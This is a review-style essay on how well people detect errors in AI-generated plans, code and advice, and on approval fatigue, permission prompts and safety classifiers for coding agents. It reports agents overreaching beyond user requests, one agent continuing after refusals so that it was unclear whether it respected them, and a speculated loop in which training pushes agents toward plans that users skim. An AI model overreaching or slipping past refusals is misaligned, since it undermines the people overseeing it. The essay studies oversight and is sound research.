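The studies above mostly used simple alarms or diagnostic programs, but people also follow wrong advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with voice assistants, cites evidence that even medically trained people who understand AI can be misled in this way.

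The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI systems. According to the report, the strength of this bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so it gives no single rate to apply to plans. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, a result that fits the inequality at least as well as it fits bias.

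### What a plan adds

An AI system's plan is a page of confident prose, unlike a cockpit alarm, which is only a few words long. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people tend to trust an AI's answer more when it is fluent, long and human-sounding, even if it is inaccurate. Participants missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. Fluent text plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

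The order of the steps may also persuade people. Someone reading a plan from top to bottom naturally checks whether each step follows from the one before. The Japan plan passes this check despite its faults, because the check covers only how the steps fit together.

A detailed plan also makes its author seem competent. A person who writes ten specific steps with prices has usually done some research, because inventing them convincingly would be hard work. A language model can write such steps in seconds, whether or not the facts are right. People who judge the model as they would a human planner will therefore trust its plan too much because of the detail. No experiment described here has isolated this effect or the effect of order.

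Plans also give instructions, and the form of advice can affect whether people accept it. Goddard describes a 2001 study by Sarter which suggested that faulty systems mislead people less when they display the current situation than when they recommend an action. A recommendation lets the user skip working out what the situation requires, and a plan lets them skip this for every step at once.

Finally, a plan gives the user a starting point before they have formed a view of their own. Psychologists call the pull of such a starting point anchoring, and often measure it as the weight of advice:

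weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Some influence is reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, but a layperson often has no first estimate to average with an AI's plan.

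## How often do ordinary users notice that a plan is wrong?

In the most direct test, He and colleagues asked 248 people to work with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed, and participants distrusted the flawed plans about as rarely as the sound ones. People did better in studies of AI-written code, data analyses and advice, but they still missed a large share of the errors.

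### An experiment with an everyday assistant

The researchers divided participants into four groups. For the first group (63 people), the assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote each plan and carried it out without help. The second group (61) could edit the plan first, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The third group (64) could not edit plans but supervised the execution. They saw each action before the assistant took it, and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. The fourth group (60) could edit plans and also supervised the execution.

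All participants said whether they trusted each plan. The calibrated answer was to trust a sound plan and to distrust a flawed plan that had not been edited. Depending on the task and the group, between 3 and 27 percent of answers were calibrated for the three flawed plans, compared with 75 to 97 percent for the three sound plans.

The table shows results for the first group, in which the assistant did everything. The last column gives the share of runs in which the assistant then completed the task correctly, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers rated the written plan.

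| Task | Written plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 percent while success ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The currency plan never worked, but nearly nine in ten people trusted it. Across all four groups, the rank correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

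### Sensitivity close to zero

These figures are enough for a rough calculation of d′, the measure of how well people told flawed plans from sound ones. In the first group, 11, 21 and 10 percent of participants distrusted the three flawed plans, an average of 14 percent. For the sound plans, the figures were 6, 13 and 19 percent, an average of 12.7 percent. If distrust counts as rejection, then

d′ = z(0.140) − z(0.127) ≈ −1.08 − (−1.14) ≈ 0.06

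The response criterion, c, is about 1.1, a strong tendency to approve. If the assistant had carried out only the plans that people trusted, the share of flawed plans among those carried out would have fallen from 50 percent to 49.6 percent. The group that supervised the execution without editing did no better on the same six plans, distrusting 11 percent of the flawed ones and 13 percent of the sound ones (d′ = −0.07).

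Averages can hide differences between individuals. The first group's figures would look much the same if one person in eight distrusted every plan and everyone else trusted every plan. The answers would be just as useless for filtering out bad plans, but nobody could use them to measure anyone's sensitivity. Smaller differences in people's thresholds for distrusting a plan also tend to make a d′ calculated from averages too low.

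Averaging over so few plans is also risky, because one unusual task can change the result. The sound plan for the Japan trip drew more distrust than two of the flawed plans, perhaps because the request was so long. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If all 378 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for d′ would run from about −0.26 to 0.38. Even at the top of that range, people who rejected 13 percent of sound plans would reject only about 22 percent of flawed ones.

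The choice of tasks may have made people look better at spotting flaws than they were. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier than the tasks with sound plans. In the main experiment, participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (rank correlation −0.29). Some of the distrust of flawed plans may therefore have been unease about moving money or letting an AI book a repair.

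### What editing and supervision changed

Of the 121 participants in the two groups that could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but their changes often did harm.

Editing slightly improved the currency plan, which failed because it put two transactions into one step. The plan's average rating rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 out of five. The share of runs that completed both transactions rose only from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, even though the interface had a button for splitting a step in two, which was the repair this plan needed.

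All three plans that were sound to begin with got worse when users edited them. Among people who edited but did not supervise, the alarm plan's rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and the share of runs that set the alarms correctly fell from 95 to 75 percent. The ratings of the flight and trip plans fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Editing also lowered the rating of the television repair plan, but made no significant difference to the credit card plan.

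One possible reason is that people removed details the assistant needed. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and one participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". A step that looks unnecessary to a reader may contain a time or name that the assistant needs for its next action. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Supervising the execution clearly helped on only one task, the trip to Japan. On that task, supervisors could override the assistant when it chose the wrong itinerary. Supervision raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent among people who had not edited the plan, and from 3 to 22 percent among those who had.

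Editing also lowered people's confidence in the plans, and supervising lowered their confidence in the execution. Neither made their trust more accurate overall. The lower confidence might have been useful if people had become more doubtful about the flawed plans in particular.

People sometimes noticed a failure in the result that they had missed in the plan. In the first group, 11 percent distrusted the currency plan, but 48 percent distrusted the execution, which had failed every time. The mistake was probably easier to see after the execution, when there was one transaction but the request was for two. The trip was harder to judge because people had to compare an itinerary with a request that included seven attractions, two travel times and a price limit. They recognised at most four in ten of the failed trips.

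Checking the result is sometimes easier than checking the plan, but it only helps if the user can still undo the mistake. For example, a traveller who doesn't notice a wrong date until they see the ticket has already paid for the flight.

### Unusual flaws and an old model

All three flaws in this experiment concerned how this particular assistant turned plans into actions, unlike a wrong date or a false claim about a rail pass. Knowing about currency, credit cards or televisions would therefore not have helped anyone find them. The tutorial on the plan format could have helped, and the editors could reopen its instructions and a list of possible actions while they worked.

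The 14 percent rejection rate therefore probably underestimates how often people would catch a wrong date or price. It is better evidence of how often they notice that a plan doesn't fit the software that carries it out. Users of real agents face such mismatches too, usually without a tutorial.

The model's age also affects the success rates in the table, which are out of date because a current agent would probably make both currency transactions from the same plan. The findings about participants' behaviour are probably less dated, because participants were responding to clear, well-organised text, which newer models write at least as well. A better model would produce fewer flawed plans, so people would approve fewer of them even if they were no better at spotting them.

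Newer systems still leave faults for users to find. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes a test of vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what to make, often without reading the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 and a commercial service called Lovable each built four small web applications in four stages. The researchers compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

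Such faults also reach the public. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one security vulnerability in 91 percent of the publicly deployed applications it examined. About two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were high or critical in severity. These figures don't measure how well people detect faults, because the builders may never have looked for them.

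### Business staff judging data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people on material closer to their own work. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company.

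The AI model Llama 3.1 70B had written and run code for each analysis. Participants saw a plain-language account of the methods and results but not the code. Their task was much like reviewing a plan after the AI has carried it out. The researchers corrected the accounts where necessary to match the code, so any flaw in the approach was visible to participants.

The researchers also did a lot to make participants suspicious. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate its methods in their own words before judging them. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

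Noticing many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another task, the AI looked for the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but considered only levels the company had tried before. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than before is an obvious option for a marketer.

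People found omissions harder to spot than mistakes in the text. When the AI chose factors for predicting sales, no participant named the ones it should have included. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year. A traveller reviewing the Japan plan would have the same difficulty noticing the missing driving permit. Ghosh and colleagues included both missing and incorrect steps in their experiment, but did not design it to compare how often people miss each type.

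Some objections were wrong. One manager thought the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Every analysis in the study contained at least one flaw, so its results cannot be used to estimate how common such false alarms would be for sound work, or to calculate d′.

Virk and Liu then suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text. They prepared new analyses with clearly separated steps and gave them to 18 new participants. Half of the analyses each person saw also listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

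The groups were too small to show which format is better. There is stronger evidence that professionals who had been warned, and who were paid to find flaws, still overlooked problems that their own jobs should have prepared them to see. Virk and Liu's explanation is that familiar knowledge is hard to apply in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants might do better with data from their own company.

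### Advice on law and money

People can do better when everything they need to check an answer is on the page. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which tests reasoning and requires no legal knowledge. Participants answered with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

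The most helpful display included written reasons for the AI's answers. People who saw it agreed with 89.2 percent of the AI's correct answers and gave the correct answer in 47.5 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. This was the only display with which participants did better than the AI would have done alone.

Some research on financial advice measures how people rate the advice rather than whether they notice errors in it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 American adults rated advice for clarity, trustworthiness, risk of financial harm and other qualities. The researchers wrote each piece of advice in the styles of an AI, a financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which some advice was falsely labeled, such as an AI's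 advice presented as an expert's.

These designs can show which style or source people prefer, but not whether people notice bad advice, because the researchers did not plant any errors. Experiments that give laypeople a medical, legal or financial plan with a known fault appear to be rare, although a fault in such a plan could do far more harm than one in a travel plan.

### Does expertise help?

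Lack of knowledge may not fully explain why laypeople miss errors, because experts miss many too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judge LLM-generated assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a program's result must meet, and the computer reports an error if the result doesn't meet it. The programmers accepted 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones.

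Programmers' confidence was about four out of five whether they were right or wrong. Their accuracy did not depend on years of experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models. They spent an average of 123 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they caught the error and 97 seconds when they missed it. Plain-language explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

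Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they worked. Many compared an assertion with the program's description one part at a time. This works well if the assertion leaves something out. One participant, for example, noticed that an assertion didn't require all the numbers to be integers.

The method works less well when every part seems to match but the logic is wrong. In one case, the program had to list the items that two lists had in common, and the assertion rejected some correct results if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion in the main experiment caught the error. Someone checking the Japan plan against the request could make the same mistake by seeing that the plan includes a rail pass for the train journeys and not asking whether the pass covers those trains.

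Physicians also accept wrong advice in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Physicians who were right at first kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time when the model was wrong, and those who were wrong at first switched 64.3 percent of the time when the model was right.

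When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77 percent, versus 34 percent otherwise) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35 percent, versus 92 percent). They were both more willing to follow the advice and worse at telling good advice from bad (d′ was about 0.4, versus 1.0). However, some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they had already accepted the advice.

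The table puts these studies on the same scale.

| Study | What people judged | Wrong output rejected | Correct output rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, first group | Plans for everyday tasks | 14% | 13% | 0.06 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions about code | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Medical advice | 65% | 36% | 0.7 |
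| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, best display | Answers to LSAT questions | At least 48% | 11% | At least 1.2 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to measure the effect of expertise. People solving reasoning puzzles had the highest d′, and they had everything they needed in front of them. The physicians' figure covers only cases in which they and the model disagreed. But the results for programmers and physicians show that people with relevant training can still be poor at catching an AI's errors.

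Reviews of earlier research suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias, at least in their usual work. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested crowdworkers who had no stake in the task and no relevant knowledge, in one case by asking them to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested experts on work unrelated to their jobs. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These add up to ten, not nine, so one of the counts must be wrong.) All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

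This pattern may have as much to do with motivation as with knowledge. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, while a doctor testing a tool for use at work has a reason to examine it carefully. People planning their own holiday lack expertise but have to live with any mistakes, so they may check more carefully than a crowdworker and still not know what to look for.

Experience within a profession may also reduce reliance on AI. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher level of experience. There were four levels, so people with more than 15 years scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced category, and the study included no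 laypeople.

Relying less on an AI can mean ignoring good advice, so it doesn't necessarily show better judgment of the AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the pathology experts changed their minds to agree with the AI about whether a sample passed a threshold for genetic testing. The change corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38.

Familiarity with AI seems to help even less than knowledge of the subject. In the experiment by He and colleagues, self-rated experience with language models was not significantly correlated with calibrated trust in plans (rank correlation 0.05). More experienced users rated the assistant as more reliable and saw less risk in using it. People with more experience of automatic assistants were also slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded (correlation −0.20). Nearly everyone trusted nearly every plan, so the experiment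 could have missed a small benefit of experience, but it showed no sign of a large one.

Programming experience seems to change how people check AI-written code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) describes a survey of 162 vibe coders, who included non-coders, novices and professional developers. Awareness of the risks was widespread, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience. A general warning would therefore repeat what many non-coders already know, without giving them a way to find the fault.

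*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 professional analysts reviewed AI-written data analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done and, when something seemed odd, checked the data to see whether the result made sense. In another study it describes, beginners accepted AI-written code without validating it. A beginner who copied the analysts' method would still need to know what a normal result looks like to notice an odd one.

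## What happens when people must approve many steps?

Participants in the experiments above judged only a few plans or answers each. Someone who works with an agent all day may face dozens or hundreds of requests, mostly for approval. People who see too many approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93 percent approval rate for prompts. The rate could have risen because the agent proposes fewer bad commands, users check less, or the prompts now cover different commands.

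These rates cover only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of those users had made the rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run everything in the script.

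### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

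Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
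| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers do at work, because a destructive command in a test environment wouldn't destroy anything of theirs. They also read single commands, so the result doesn't show how many errors people would catch in a plan. Anthropic published the figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

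The post does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3 percent, as Claude Code's users do with prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, which would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but were very ready to approve. Without the actual false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether the decline from 17 to 5 percent came from worse judgement or greater readiness to approve.

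Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, not a change measured in the same person. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference.

### Do people read plans more carefully?

Anthropic takes the 39 percent rejection rate as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than prompts. But it does not define a rejection, and Claude Code users who want a change can send the agent back to keep planning. They might do this because they prefer a different design or have remembered another requirement, without having found an error.

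A plan also contains more to object to than a single prompt. A person who rejects 3 percent of prompts, each independently, has a 39 percent chance of rejecting at least one of 16 (1 − 0.97^16). If a typical plan covers 16 commands, people could reject 39 percent of plans without examining each step any more closely than they examine a prompt. People who see only a few plans can also miss most of the errors, as the experiment by He and colleagues showed.

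### Why repeated approval weakens checking

One reason people become less careful when approving steps is habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. A third of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

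Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, also declines during long periods of watching. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Plans and approval prompts also stay on the screen until the user responds, so the vigilance experiments are more relevant to someone watching an agent's trace as it works than to someone approving its steps.

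Rarity is a problem even when reviewers can take as long as they like. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005. People searched displays that somewhat resembled X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

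The effect also appears among professionals. The trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers in normal clinical work, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when those cases were part of a set where cancer was common.

Part of the explanation is that people change their threshold for reporting a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. The formula for the best threshold implies that some of this change is sensible, but not when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

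Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the wrong button. They asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed without correction | Missed with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting participants correct their responses removed most of the effect of rarity. An undo button, or a few seconds' delay before a command runs, might therefore help people who click through prompts quickly. These measures would help less with a long plan. The participants were making quick decisions, averaging less than three seconds per display, and a traveller who has never heard of an international driving permit will not realise after pressing "approve" that the plan left it out.

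### Better AI and rarer errors

The low-prevalence effect implies that improving an AI system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and reviewers miss errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If 500 actions are wrong, the reviewers miss 35, or 7% of the errors. If the agent improves until only 10 are wrong, they miss 3, or 30%.

The user is much safer with the better agent. The number of errors has fallen by a factor of 50, but the number that get past the reviewer has fallen by a factor of only about 12. If the user then gives the agent work in which each mistake does more than 12 times as much harm, the expected harm goes up.

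Reviewers may miss a rare kind of error even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly finds wrong dates in an agent's plans may become good at checking dates but remain poor at noticing a missing permit.

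In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI also weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over more of a job, operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are less prepared to step in when the system fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could lead agents to write more such plans, and users would then check even less.

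This position paper draws on other people's research, and its claims are not equally well supported. The tester experiment fits the claim that attention fades within a session, although a break might restore attention. The loss of skill would take months or years and mainly concerns experts. Laypeople don't have the skill to begin with, but they may never acquire it if an agent always does the work. The paper presents the feedback loop as a risk, without evidence that it has already happened.

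The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while a long task is still running. The approval figures also suggest that people do adapt, but often by no longer reading the prompts.

### How practitioners decide

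Developers check some permission requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the permission questions. Of these, 77 percent said they check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. In the interviews, people also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

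Almost half of the respondents said that they read requests carefully, a third said that they skim, and a fifth said that they approve by default. These are self-reports, and the testers' results suggest that people may read less carefully than they think. Time pressure also affects how much people read. One interviewee said that they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read any of the generated code.

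Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are blocking one action or ruling out a whole approach. They also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may have clicked "allow" only to get on with their work.

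### Asking less often

One remedy is to ask people to approve only the steps that are risky or hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

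Asking people to approve fewer steps saves them effort and makes errors more common among the steps they still review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a filter selects 180 for human review, including 18 of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous commands the reviewer sees rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. At the miss rates that Fleck and Mitroff measured without correction, the reviewer misses three or four of the 18, and the filter lets through the other two. Between five and six dangerous commands run, compared with about six if the reviewer had seen all 1,000. The filter barely improves safety, but the reviewer checks less than a fifth as many commands.

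In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested selective asking with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

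| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, which referred some actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the participant set beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants and approved only actions that the task required. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70 percent of the prompts, up from 39 percent, but participants did not block more of them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire people much, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of asking less often.

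In the group that set rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked to approve actions, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching ones they saw. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision.

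The group that decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60 percent of the overreach and only 6 percent of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The prompts described each action in plain language, overreach was common, and people had only to judge whether an action fitted the request, which laypeople can do without knowing what a command does. Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes, since a person could reasonably want the $12 travel insurance the agent offered to buy.

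### Grouping steps into one review

Another remedy is to have people review the whole plan once instead of answering many prompts. Separate prompts can hide a problem in how the steps combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tests an approval screen organised by consequence, points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete a sequence that the user has forbidden. For example, a user might allow an agent to read a client list and to send an email, but not to email the list to anyone.

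A review before the work starts can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, and a single review at the end may come too late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a model for placing checks during a task. The 48 people who tried it finished tasks 13.5 percent faster on average than with one check at the end, and 81 percent preferred the intermediate checks. In an earlier interview study, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step also had little appeal, and one person would rather have done the task by hand than do so.

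A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes k minutes and finds any error, each step takes t minutes, and each step has a small probability p of going wrong. After an error, the agent has to redo the work from that point. The number of steps between checks that minimises the total time is then approximately

n = √(2k ÷ (p × t))

If a check takes one minute, a step takes half a minute, and 2 percent of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 14 steps. If only 0.5 percent go wrong, the interval doubles to about 28 steps. This calculation assumes the agent can redo the work. Redoing the work can't reverse a payment or a permanent deletion, so each of these needs its own check immediately beforehand. The calculation also assumes the user recognises every error, which laypeople clearly do not.

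### Planting known errors

Airports show their screeners fake threats to keep them alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, which adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

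Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the detection of real ones. In one of their four experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers inserted extra displays that always contained a target, and one of the two letters appeared in 80 percent of them. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. False alarms remained rare throughout.

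Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

For AI plans, the largest difficulty is choosing which errors to plant. Planting wrong dates would probably teach reviewers to look for wrong dates, and might distract them from unstated assumptions. A company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and the most dangerous ones may be new. The system must also prevent a planted error from being carried out if the reviewer approves it.

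Planted errors can also be used to measure how well people review, but this takes many plans. If a company plants an error in one plan out of 20, a reviewer must read 400 plans to meet 20 planted errors. Even then, someone who catches 12 of the 20 could have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors, also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

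### Accountability and second reviewers

Besides the study of accountable pilots by Mosier and colleagues, an experiment published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 gives some support for making people answer for the result. Making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

An employer who rewards speed gives reviewers a reason to check less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. Accountability helps less when travellers plan their own holidays, because they already suffer the consequences of a mistake. It may make them read more carefully, but it does not give them knowledge they lack, such as that they need a driving permit.

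Adding a second person has been less effective in automation research. It did not help the students in Skitka's flight task, and Mosier and colleagues reported in 2001 that two professional pilots together made about as many errors as one alone. For visual search, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers miss different errors. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent. If they always miss the same ones, they still catch only 60 percent. Anthropic's experiment shows that overlap can also limit the gain from combining a person with a machine. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Combining the two would have stopped 943 commands,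 six more than the classifier stopped alone.

A second layperson probably has many of the same knowledge gaps as the first. For the Japan plan, a friend who has driven abroad would be a better second reviewer than another first-time visitor. The two reviewers should also check the plan separately, so that the second does not just trust the first's approval.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret and override the system's output, and remain alert to automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a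 match separately before anyone acts on it. An ordinary travel assistant or coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for a particular system may therefore have changed, and can be checked in the current text of the Act.

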